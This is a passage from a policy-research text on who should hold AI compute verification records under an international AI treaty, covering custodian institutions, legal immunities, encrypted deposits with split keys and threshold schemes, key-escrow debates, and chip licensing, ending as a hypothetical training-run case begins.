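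## An international custodian for compute records: mandate, seat and staff

An international custodian would keep compute records for states that do not trust each other with them. Researchers have written far more about how to check these records than about who should keep them.

### Custody in the treaty proposals

The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would create a Coalition Technical Body under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Within 120 days, each member state would send this body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations and, where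 available, their serial numbers. States would also report medium-sized training runs before starting them, along with all the training code and data.

The technical body's staff could read the code and data at the training site under supervision, and a log would record their access. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. However, the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, so it might end up holding model weights.

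Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China without filtering it. Between those two countries, the body would be a relay rather than a neutral custodian. China's chip register, for example, would reach Washington with the coordinates included. Other members would send their records to both powers without an equal right to see the records of either power. MIRI's researchers expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis, which is plausible. But Article XIII bars states from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide which article prevails where the two conflict.

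*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center for examining records rather than keeping them. The inspected state would keep its plaintext at home and send encrypted data to the center, where software would check it and then verifiably delete it. A third country or an international institution would run the building, but both rival states would inspect the hardware, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory if it feared an attack. That right suits a building that holds plaintext only briefly, but not an archive, where a state that had cheated could use it to destroy the evidence.

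Harack and colleagues distinguish between direct verification, in which a state or an international body examines the activity itself, and indirect verification, which relies on intermediaries such as national regulators. They take no position on whether an international institution should manage verification. Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, is closer to the indirect kind. The agency would harmonize and monitor national rules for advanced AI, and only states with certified rules could import advanced chips. Such an agency could leave most records with national regulators, so it would not have to guard them itself. The United States and China would then each have to rely on records kept by the other's regulator.

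Baker and colleagues also keep storage national. Their appendix on storage considers only archives held by the side demonstrating its compliance. They suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and submit them when asked, so a ministry using a commercial AI service would not have to leave its prompts with the company. The inspected state could also store only a random sample, which the verifying state would pick from a list of hashes without seeing the data. A smaller archive leaves less to steal, but nobody could later examine the records left out of the sample.

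Other designs do not name a custodian. The executive summary by Scher and Thiergart does not say who would run the trusted data center where they propose to rerun workloads. Cankaya asks where the "verifier" should physically be, and suggests a proxy near or even inside the inspected state's facility. The location matters because the inspected state could drop some of the hashes as they travel by cable to the verifier. To expose this, Cankaya suggests that the network taps sign running summaries of the hashes they have sent. One of Cankaya's sample treaty rules would also have developers commit to every saved version of a model by sending hashes, but no weights, to at least one independent governing body.

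### What the custodian would hold, and in how many places

The less a custodian can read, the less states have to trust it. It can also do less when a state stops cooperating.

| What the custodian holds | If a thief copies the archive | If the inspected state loses or withholds its own records |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | The thief can read everything | The custodian can supply the records |
| Encrypted copies without the key | The thief still needs the key | The custodian can supply them once the key holders cooperate |
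| Commitments only | The thief learns almost nothing | The custodian can show that records are missing but cannot restore them |

Plaintext suits records the custodian must use every week, mainly chip inventories, while encrypted copies suit records that nobody can recreate, such as camera footage and power readings.

Commitments are the better choice for workload logs, partly because the logs are so large. In the earlier example, a site with 100,000 chips produced 1,260 petabytes of output in a year. Copying that abroad would take a link running at about 320 gigabits per second all year. By contrast, a register of a million chips, at 100 bytes each, would take up 100 megabytes.

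Storing copies in several countries protects against loss but makes theft more likely. Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of losing its copy and a 1% chance of leaking it, and the sites fail independently. With three sites instead of one, the chance of losing every copy falls from 2% to 0.0008%, while the chance of at least one leak rises from 1% to about 3%. A leak of commitments would hardly matter, so the custodian should copy them widely. For encrypted footage, two sites are probably enough. A chip inventory needs fewer backups, because inspectors could count the chips again.

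Multiple sites also weaken each host country's bargaining position. Harack and colleagues point out that if several countries have neutral facilities, none can extract concessions by threatening to close its own.

### Staff, money and the head of the organization

A custodian can hire permanent staff or borrow specialists from governments on secondment. Permanent staff depend on the organization for their careers, which makes it easier for them to refuse requests from their home governments. But few people understand large AI clusters, companies pay them very well, and their knowledge would be out of date after some years in a treaty organization. Seconded staff bring current knowledge and can reassure their government that nobody is mishandling its records. But they later return to work for that government, with knowledge of whatever records they have read.

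The custodian could therefore give permanent staff the jobs that involve readable records. Seconded staff from both rivals could guard the building and watch the hardware, where their suspicion of each other would be useful. Cankaya similarly suggests that inspectors work in teams of mixed backgrounds and watch each other.

To stop secrets from leaving with departing staff, Harack and colleagues suggest barring people who have read them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. The most extreme version would have these people live and work in an isolated place for years, which the researchers consider unworkable in most cases. Even the moderate rule is expensive. If the custodian employs an assessor for four years and then pays that person to stay out of the industry for three, it pays seven years of salary for four years of work.

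Inspected states will insist on a right to reject individual inspectors. In MIRI's draft agreement, both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors. The technical body would help the two sides maintain lists of approved people in advance, because the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours, too soon to argue over names. A state could still reject every competent candidate. To limit this, the treaty could let each state strike up to a fifth of the candidates without giving reasons and require reasons for any further objection. The same right should cover archive staff who can read that state's plaintext, but it need not cover those who handle only hashes.

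Under the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget and must adopt it unanimously. Either the United States or China could therefore cut off the custodian's funding by refusing to approve a budget, which would attract less attention than withdrawing from the treaty. Because a custodian is most useful when its members are in dispute, the treaty should fix contributions for several years at a time and let the old budget continue if the council cannot agree on a new one.

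The head of the technical body would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The council could recall the head only by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could do it alone. But either could block a second term, which would give the head a reason to avoid displeasing them during the first. A single term of six or seven years would remove that pressure.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had no such safeguard in April 2002, when its members voted, at the urging of the United States, to remove its director-general, José Bustani, before his term ended. An administrative tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post.

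Each council member could also veto the technical body's decisions. A veto over new rules is reasonable, but if it extended to individual records, an inspected state could block the release of evidence against it. The treaty should list acts that the head must perform without waiting for instructions, such as telling all members that a site's hashes have stopped arriving.

### What makes a seat neutral in law

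Even in a neutral country, the local police and courts have power over an international organization's building unless the government agrees to limit that power in a host-state agreement with the organization. Such an agreement normally makes the premises inviolable, so officials cannot enter without the organization's consent. The International Criminal Court's agreement on privileges and immunities has a separate article on the inviolability of its premises. If the archives are inviolable too, a court cannot order a search of the servers. Staff receive immunity for their official acts, so a prosecutor cannot force them to testify about a file.

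These protections have to extend beyond headquarters, because inspectors travel and backups may be in other countries. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects its archives wherever they are, which would cover a laptop in an inspector's luggage. The OPCW has similar protection in any place under a member's jurisdiction or control. According to the preamble of the OPCW's *禁止化学武器组织与[协定国]关于禁止化学武器组织特权和豁免的协定*, a model agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention also protects members' delegates and the organization's staff, and an annex sets out the staff's immunities during verification. The OPCW defines the details in agreements with individual states. A compute custodian would need such agreements above all with the United States and China, because its inspectors would spend most of their time there.

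Immunity binds only the governments that have accepted it. It does not stop spies, and it may not cover a private cloud company that its home government can order to hand over data, so the custodian should own its servers. Immunity can also protect an employee who sells a file, because the host country might be unable to prosecute until the organization waived it. The UN convention requires the Secretary-General to waive immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. A compute treaty could go further and require a waiver whenever there is credible evidence that an employee has leaked a record.

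No agreement removes the host's physical advantages. Harack and colleagues note that the host could seize the building by force, control which people and equipment reach it, and monitor the signals that leave it. They therefore prefer a host that is not strongly aligned with either rival.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia already keeps government data abroad under this kind of protection. It runs much of its administration on digital registers and feared losing them in a cyberattack or invasion, so in June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to store copies in a data center that Luxembourg's government owns.

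The arrangement is known as a data embassy, although the server room is not part of a diplomatic mission. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies and their archives but was not written for rented server rooms, so Estonia and Luxembourg wrote a separate treaty that gives the room similar protection. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and Luxembourg's courts cannot order a search or seizure of the equipment.

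If China stored an encrypted backup of its inspection footage in Singapore on the same terms, a fire in a Chinese data center would no longer destroy the only copy. The United States would gain little else, because China would own the backup and could delete it or refuse to open it, much as Iran withheld its recordings from the IAEA. For the backup to be useful for verification, the agreement would have to give the custodian rights of its own. For example, it could let the custodian control physical access to the backup and bar China from deleting anything before an agreed date.

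Estonia also had an easier choice of host, because Luxembourg is a fellow member of the European Union and NATO and has no obvious reason to want Estonia's land records. Any country that hosted American or Chinese compute records would come under pressure from the other side to ignore improper access to them.

### Candidate institutions

A new treaty body could have exactly the mandate the agreement needs, and the United States and China could settle its rules before joining. Other governments might distrust a body whose rules those two had settled, especially if the two also received everyone's records. It would also take time to set up. States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the OPCW started work only when the convention took effect in April 1997. MIRI's draft agreement allows 120 days for the first chip registers, so a temporary secretariat would have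 to receive them, as the CTBTO's temporary secretariat has done with test-ban data.

The United Nations has 193 member states, established immunities, and offices in Geneva and Vienna as well as New York. In 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but neither has a mandate to hold monitoring data. The Assembly cannot force states to supply records. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Other governments have reason to distrust New York as a seat, because the United States controls who gets a visa. In 1988 it refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, so the General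 Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

The international network of AI safety institutes has much more technical expertise. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, founded it with the European Union in November 2024. China was not a founding member and could reasonably see the network as a group of American partners. The network links national agencies and has no inviolable archive, so a record entrusted to it would in practice be held by one government. Its members could still help by testing evaluation software and agreeing on file formats, neither of which requires access to secrets.

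The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 31 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The United States has not joined.

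WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Cao and Sun report that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries in the Global South. Neither the aims nor the spokesman's description includes inspecting data centers or storing monitoring records, so WAICO's members would probably have to give it a new mandate.

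Supporters can argue that WAICO gives a voice to countries that have had little say over AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that every nation needs "a seat at the table" at the Shanghai conference where Xi Jinping announced WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is a good argument for broad membership, but it does not settle where to keep sensitive records. China initiated WAICO and hosts it, so Washington would object to leaving American records in Shanghai, much as Beijing would object to an archive in New York.

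A custodian that both the United States and China could accept would probably have to be new, small and based in a third country. Vienna is a practical choice because Austria already hosts the IAEA and the CTBTO, and both countries deal with them there. The UN, WAICO and the safety institutes could still each store a copy of every state's salted commitments.

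## Encrypted deposits and split keys

An encrypted deposit is a copy of a record that a custodian stores but cannot read. The inspected state encrypts the record and sends it abroad, and several other parties each hold one piece of the decryption key, called a key share. Unlike a commitment, a deposit lets other countries recover a record that the inspected state has lost or refuses to produce. However, enough key holders acting together could read the records without a good reason, and nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad.

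### Sealing a record

Suppose a camera in a Chinese data center records an hour of footage. A computer beside it generates a random key, encrypts the footage with that key, and encrypts the key with the deposit's public key. It sends the encrypted footage and the encrypted key to an archive in Singapore. Anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it, and that private key is split among the holders. The computer can therefore add thousands of records without contacting the holders.

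Each record should have its own random key. If the holders agree to open one hour of footage, they unlock one 32-byte key, and the rest of the archive stays encrypted.

The custodian and the key holders should also be separate organizations. If the custodian has no key shares and the key holders have no files, a spy has to penetrate both to read the data.

### Shamir's scheme

The standard way to split a key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open it. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method avoids this by using a polynomial curve to split the key.

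In the simplest case, any two holders can recover the secret. The dealer (whoever splits the secret) draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder a different point on it. Two points determine a line, so two holders can reconstruct it together, but one holder cannot do so alone because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

Computers do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. Modulo 17, for example, 17 counts as 0 and 22 counts as 5. Let the secret be 7 and let the dealer pick a random slope of 5:

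*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 17)

The first holder receives *f*(1) = 12, the second *f*(2) = 17, which becomes 0, and the third *f*(3) = 22, which becomes 5.

Now suppose the first and third holders meet. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, the value changes from 12 to 5, which is a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17. That change takes two steps, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

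On their own, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 12. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share gives no information about the secret, however much computing power the holder has. Real systems use a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶. A higher threshold needs a curve with more bends. For 3 of 5, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix.

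A thief might steal one share in January and another in June. To guard against this, the holders can refresh their shares by adding points from a random line that passes through zero. With the line 4*x*, they add 4, 8 and 12, and the shares 12, 0 and 5 become 16, 8 and 0. The secret is still 7, but a thief who combines the first holder's old 12 with the third holder's new 0 gets 1. The holders must destroy their old shares, because any two of them still reveal the secret.

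### A key that nobody has held whole

In Shamir's secret sharing, the dealer who splits the key knows the whole key. This does no harm if the inspected state splits the key to its own records, since it already knows what they contain. But if both rivals use the same deposit key, neither can be allowed to know it.

Designers of electronic elections have the same problem, because no single official should be able to decrypt individual votes. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, reviews the usual solution, in which every holder acts as a dealer. Each holder picks a random secret, splits it, sends one share to each of the others, and then adds up the shares it has received.

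Suppose three holders choose the lines 3 + 2*x*, 10 + 8*x* and 11 + 12*x*. These add up to 7 + 5*x* modulo 17, the same line as before. The first holder's shares from the three lines are 5, 1 and 6, which sum to 12. Nobody has computed the number 7, and computing it requires two holders to cooperate.

Each holder publishes a value derived from its secret, and these values are combined to form the deposit's public key. A dishonest holder who waits to see the others' values can choose its own so that it already knows the private key matching the combined public key. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published election protocol was open to this attack when most of the holders were dishonest. To prevent it, all the holders can commit to their values before anyone discloses one, or each can prove that it knows the secret behind its own value. Rivals should insist on one of these safeguards,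 since either may suspect the other of controlling most of the holders.

The holders can also decrypt a record without ever assembling the key. In ElGamal encryption, which most of these election systems use, each locked record comes with a number *A*, and unlocking it requires *A* raised to the power of the private key. Each holder raises *A* to the power of its own share and sends in the result. In a toy version where exponents wrap around at 17, the first and third holders send *A*¹² and *A*⁵. Anyone can combine them:

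(*A*¹²)¹⁰ × (*A*⁵)⁸ = *A*¹⁶⁰ = *A*⁷

The last step works because 160 is 9 × 17 + 7. The multipliers 10 and 8 depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public. *A*⁷ unlocks this one record. With realistically large numbers, nobody can feasibly work back from *A*⁷ to the 7 that would unlock the other records.

Shoup (2025) presents a practical scheme of this kind in which the holders don't need to communicate with each other. The security proof covers an attacker who chooses which holders to corrupt during the attack, as an intelligence service would. The US standards agency NIST is developing standards for threshold methods, but Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) point out that researchers still define the security of threshold encryption in different ways. A treaty should therefore specify which definition the scheme must meet.

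### Encryption that has to last for decades

Shoup's scheme and ElGamal both depend on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. This weakness became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The newly found weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and both companies support the US government's call to adopt those standards faster.

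For most internet traffic, switching to a new encryption standard solves most of the problem. A deposit is more exposed, because the custodian can re-encrypt its own copy but not one that a thief has already taken. The danger is greatest for data center coordinates, which stay sensitive the longest.

*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic research model found a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new standards. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it poses no practical threat. A panel of cryptographers nevertheless advised organizations to combine schemes that have different mathematical foundations. A deposit could do this by encrypting each record's random key in two layers, one for each scheme, so that a thief would have to break both.

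For a few very sensitive records, the inspected state could avoid public-key cryptography by splitting each record's random key with Shamir's method and sending the shares by courier. A thief with the encrypted file would then have to break the cipher on the record or steal enough shares to rebuild the key. Courier delivery would be practical for a chip inventory that changes every three months, but not for hourly footage.

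### Checking what is in the deposit

A state could deposit random noise and hope that nobody ever opened it. If the state splits the key and hands out the shares, the shares might not reconstruct the key. Kilian and Leighton (1994), in *Failsafe Key Escrow*, note that Shamir's original secret-sharing scheme does not protect against a dealer who hands out useless shares.

Verifiable secret sharing fixes this by letting each holder check its share on arrival. In the example with 7 + 5*x*, the dealer publishes *g*⁷ and *g*⁵, where *g* is an agreed public number. The third holder multiplies *g*⁷ by the cube of *g*⁵ to get *g*²², which equals *g*⁵, and checks that raising *g* to its own share, 5, gives the same result. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly extract the secret from the published values.

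This test shows that the shares produce a key, but not that the key decrypts anything useful. Kilian and Leighton showed this problem in an escrow system designed by the cryptographer Silvio Micali. A user could hide a second public key in the digits of the first, give the trustees valid shares of the first private key, and have friends encrypt their messages with the second public key. The shares would pass all the trustees' checks, but the trustees could not read the messages. Kilian and Leighton proposed that the user and the authority choose the key together, so that the user cannot hide anything in it.

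When the holders generate the deposit's key themselves, the inspected state cannot play this trick. But it could encrypt a file privately before sealing it, and the holders would then open the outer layer and find another they could not read.

Testing for this does not require the holders. The inspected state can feed the plaintext of a randomly chosen record into the evaluation room, along with the random numbers it used to seal it. The computers there check the plaintext against the earlier commitment, seal it again in the same way, and compare the result with the custodian's file. If the two files match, the deposit is genuine, and no official has read it. If 1% of the deposits were bad, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad deposit.

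### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold makes it easier for thieves to collect enough shares, and a high one makes it more likely that absent holders will block a legitimate request. Suppose there are five holders. Each has a 5% chance that someone compromises its share and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, and these events are all independent. If *p* is the chance of compromise, the chance that thieves obtain at least *k* of *n* shares is

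Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. The same formula gives the chance of a blockage, which happens when more than *n* − *k* holders are unavailable.

| Threshold | Chance of a leak | Chance of a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

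A single holder with the whole key would have a 5% chance of leaking it and a 10% chance of being unavailable. A 3-of-5 scheme makes both failures much less likely. Shamir recommended choosing *n* = 2*k* − 1, where *n* is the number of shares and *k* is the number needed to recover the secret. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if two shares are destroyed and thieves copy two of the remaining three, the holders can still recover the secret, but the thieves have too few shares to do so.

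A 5-of-5 rule may appeal to governments that fear leaks above all, but if any holder loses a key, nobody can read the archive again. In November 2025, a lost key prevented the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, from decrypting the result of its online election. Decryption required the keys of all three trustees, and one trustee had irretrievably lost theirs, according to the announcement that Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. As heise online's *WTF* explained, the IACR had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out.

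The IACR voided the election and chose a 2-of-3 threshold for the rerun, as Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The new threshold lets any two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent and which a reader of the post asked about. With the probabilities used above, moving from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 cuts the chance of a blockage from 27% to 2.8% but raises the chance of a leak from about 0.01% to 0.7%. The IACR also replaced the trustee and promised clearer written procedures, according to Turner in the technology site Digit. Key holders for a treaty would need such procedures too, and they should rehearse every few months by opening a dummy record, so that they discover a lost share before an emergency.

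### Holders who run the same software

The figures in the table assume that the holders fail independently, but election trustees rarely fail independently. Benaloh and colleagues found that real trustees usually run software from a single supplier on machines they did not choose, and follow instructions on which buttons to press. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees' devices and backup copies of the keys were stored together in safes that the election administrator controlled. An administrator who wanted to read votes could have supplied software that leaked the keys.

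If all five holders use the same program, and it has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of a leak is at least 1%, whatever the threshold. That is about eight times the 0.12% in the table for 3 of 5. Switzerland's postal service, which runs an online voting system, holds its four election keys on machines with four different operating systems. Treaty key holders should go further and each write their own decryption program from a common specification.

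Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing human trustees with secure hardware that records every decryption and signs the log. Auditors could then confirm that nobody had opened anything extra, provided the hardware worked as its manufacturer promised. But the two processor technologies they name come from Intel and AMD, both American companies. China would want some key holders to use hardware from other countries, and the United States would distrust Chinese hardware for the same reason.

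### Holders who belong to blocs

Political loyalty undermines independence even more than shared software does. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two of five shares, China and a partner hold two, and a neutral country holds the fifth. If the threshold is three shares and each bloc always votes together, the neutral country decides every disputed request.

The neutral party also becomes the best target for both intelligence services. A rival that already controls two shares needs only the neutral party's share, and its chance of stealing that share is 5%, more than 40 times the 0.12% in the table. If the inspected state's bloc refuses a legitimate request, the request fails whenever the neutral party is absent, which has a 10% chance of happening. For disputed requests, this arrangement is no better than giving the whole key to one neutral country.

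More neutral holders would help. The next table covers the case where each rival bloc always pools its shares, its opponent guards its own perfectly, and the inspected state's bloc refuses every request.

| Seats | Threshold | Chance that a rival reads records secretly | Chance of a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for each bloc, 1 neutral | 3 of 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 for each bloc, 3 neutrals | 3 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
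| 1 for each bloc, 5 neutrals | 4 of 7 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

In the last row, the rival needs three of the five neutral shares, so the odds are the same as for 3 of 5 in the earlier table. Only the neutral seats provide protection in a dispute; the rivals' own seats add none. It may be hard to find five countries that both Washington and Beijing consider neutral. The five must also be independent of each other, and they would not be if, for example, they all bought their government computer systems from one company.

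If neutral countries hold enough seats, they could open a deposit without either rival. Designers can prevent this by cutting the key into two parts, both needed to open a deposit. Both rivals receive a copy of the first part, and the neutral countries split the second among themselves. Opening a deposit then requires at least one rival and enough neutral countries, so neither rival has a veto.

### A veto for the inspected state

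Governments may reject a scheme that lets other countries read their records against their will. The obvious concession is to require key shares from each rival as well as from a quorum of neutral countries. Nobody can then open the inspected state's deposits without its consent, as long as it guards its own share.

It could also refuse every request. Shamir warned in 1979 that giving each member of a group a veto can paralyze the group. With a veto, a deposit would be little more than a backup in a data embassy. The data would survive a fire at home, but a government with something to hide could still block access to it.

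One remedy is to treat refusal as a breach. A state that had not supplied its key share by a deadline set in the treaty would face the same consequences as if the record had proved a violation. The penalty must be at least that severe, or a guilty state would refuse. An innocent state might also refuse because the record showed a secret military project, and it would suffer the same penalty. This rule also removes most of the reason for having a deposit, because Cankaya's design already penalizes missing plaintext using commitments alone. If a state can veto decryption but is in breach when it does, the deposit's main advantage is that a state whose own copy has burned can still prove its innocence.

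Another remedy is to replace the veto with a delay. The inspected state splits a spare copy of its key share among the neutral countries, with a high threshold for recovering it, such as 4 of 5. If the state does not answer a request within, say, 72 hours, they combine their pieces and proceed without it. This gives the state three days to object, negotiate or offer other evidence. The state risks four neutral countries colluding to act early, which has a 0.003% chance under the earlier assumptions. A forbidden training run might take only 100 hours and be mostly finished after a 72-hour wait, so this remedy is better for investigating a past violation than for stopping one in progress.

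A treaty could also allow a veto for only some deposits. If key holders wrongly opened footage of seals and server racks, the harm would be limited, so a delay should be enough protection. The inspected state would probably insist on a full veto over any deposit that might contain model weights or customers' prompts, and the other side would then have to rely on the breach rule.

### Clipper and its critics

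The best-known attempt at split-key access was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993. Clipper would have encrypted phone calls and data while letting the authorities decrypt them with legal permission. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch of one government, so the split offered less protection than two independent holders would have.

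Hoyle and Mitchell, in *On solutions to the key escrow problem*, explain why Clipper could not have worked internationally. It relied on an encryption algorithm that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and meant to keep secret, and control of the keys would have been lost once anyone else knew the algorithm. Other countries would also never have widely accepted a system in which one country controlled all the keys. An encrypted deposit avoids both problems if it uses published algorithms and has key holders in several countries. It does not solve another problem Hoyle and Mitchell describe, which is that countries have different rules on who may read encrypted messages, and a warrant from one country usually has no force in another. A treaty would have to replace these different rules with a single rule on access.

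*Encapsulated Key Escrow* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1996) sets out critics' more basic objection to key escrow, which is that everyone's privacy depends on the authority and its trustees obeying the rules. If a less trustworthy government takes over, it can recover every key at once and start reading messages in bulk. Later critics added that access systems make networks more complicated and give attackers a target. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) lists their arguments and cites the Salt Typhoon attack, in which intruders exploited the wiretapping systems of US phone carriers. By 2015, two former NSA directors and a former homeland security secretary had also publicly opposed key escrow.

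Supporters of treaty deposits can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a deposit contains only records a government has agreed to supply, whereas Clipper would have covered the private conversations of people who had no say in the arrangement. A deposit also leaves the original systems alone, so breaking into the archive does not give an attacker access to the data center. But an AI company's customers have not agreed to anything, and their prompts might be in the workload logs. New governments in two or three key-holding countries could also still open everything their predecessors had promised to protect.

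In *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues argue that escrow is dangerous because whoever has the key can decrypt anything, whether or not the legal conditions are met, and can do so without leaving a trace. They want decryption to be mathematically impossible until a request appears in a public log. Witness encryption, the cryptographic tool that would achieve this, is not yet practical. Existing substitutes rely on a committee of key holders who release their shares only after the log entry appears, and Bruschi and colleagues acknowledge that enough colluding members could decrypt in private. A public log would still be useful for a treaty deposit, because it would expose a key holder that answered improper requests through the normal system.

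### Delay as a defense against mass decryption

Bellare and Goldwasser proposed a way to let trustees open a few records but not all. Each secret key goes inside a "time capsule", an encoding that takes a fixed amount of computing to open. The trustees split the capsule among themselves, so they have to pool their pieces before they can start the computation. When they receive their pieces, they can check that the capsule contains the right key and will take the stated amount of computing to open.

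Shamir had earlier proposed giving the trustees most of a key and making them find the remaining digits by trial and error. Bellare and Goldwasser noted that the authority could not verify the digits it received. In some later versions, it could also work out the missing digits in advance, so the delay would be over before anyone authorized access. Splitting the whole capsule prevents this, because nobody can start solving the puzzle until the pieces are combined.

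Suppose opening one capsule takes 10,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips could open it in an hour for a legitimate request, a tolerable delay even when a forbidden training run might be under way. But a colluding group would need 87.6 billion chip-hours to open all 8.76 million entries in the workload log from the earlier example. That would occupy 10 million chips, about half of the world's frontier AI chips, for a year.

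The states most likely to abuse the deposit have more computing power than anyone else, and their chips improve every year, while a capsule's difficulty is fixed once it is sealed. A specialized chip might open capsules far faster than a general-purpose one. Some puzzles must be solved step by step, so extra chips do not speed up any one of them, but a state could still solve many at once. Delay also does not protect a single valuable file, because a rival would readily use 10,000 chip-hours to obtain a set of model weights. Capsules are therefore worth adding to large archives of small records, such as logs and footage.

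### Keys that control chips

Split keys could also control what AI chips are allowed to do. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it has a valid license. It also proposes a more flexible design, in which a secure processor monitors the data entering and leaving the chip and blocks computations that break the rules. A quorum of authorized parties could change those rules by approving an update to the chip's firmware (its built-in software).

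Here the holders would share a signing key, which approves instructions, instead of a decryption key. Shamir's method works for both, and his example was a company whose checks need the approval of any three executives. The two keys should be separate, so that a country that helps approve licenses gains no power to read records. Chips that enforce the rules themselves would also produce fewer records to guard. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favor this local approach because governments may not accept chips that "call home" with details of their work.

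Losing a quorum of decryption holders delays an investigation, while losing a quorum of license holders makes chips stop working when their licenses expire. Suppose licenses last a month, renewal requires 3 of 5 holders, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, as assumed earlier. The chance of missing a given renewal is 0.86%, and the chance of missing at least one in a year is about 10%. That risk would be unacceptable for a data center that runs hospitals' software, so licenses would need to overlap by several weeks.

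Deliberate refusal is a more serious danger. A quorum that can withhold licenses can shut down another country's AI industry for reasons unrelated to the treaty. After Beijing's reaction to the mere possibility of remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips, it is hard to imagine China giving that power to a group it could not block, and the United States would be no more willing. But if each government can block the renewal of the other's licenses, each can shut down the other's data centers. Licensing is therefore a poor fit for a treaty between rivals, unless chips keep running under their existing rules when the key holders disagree.

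A veto is much safer for firmware updates. If one side blocks an update, the chips keep enforcing the old rules and nobody loses anything immediately. Requiring both rivals' signatures is also more important here, because an update can undo the separation between controlling chips and reading records. The secure processor has access to everything that enters and leaves the chip, so a malicious update could make it copy model weights or prompts to an outsider. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the whole design to be open source so that all parties can examine it. Each government should also be able to read every update's code, build the firmware from it independently, and confirm that the result matches the version it is about to sign.

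## Granting access: from a suspicion to a verdict

An access procedure determines how a government that suspects another of cheating can have the records examined, and how much it learns from them. A forbidden training run can finish before a slow procedure produces an answer, but rivals can file requests to spy if the procedure is easy to use.

### An invented case: a cluster that draws power like a training run

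In this hypothetical case, a treaty forbids training runs of more than 1 million chip-hours, and one state has declared that its cluster of 10,000 chips is for serving users. The site's power meter then picks up the one-second cycle typical of training. At full output, the cluster could reach the treaty's limit in 100 hours.

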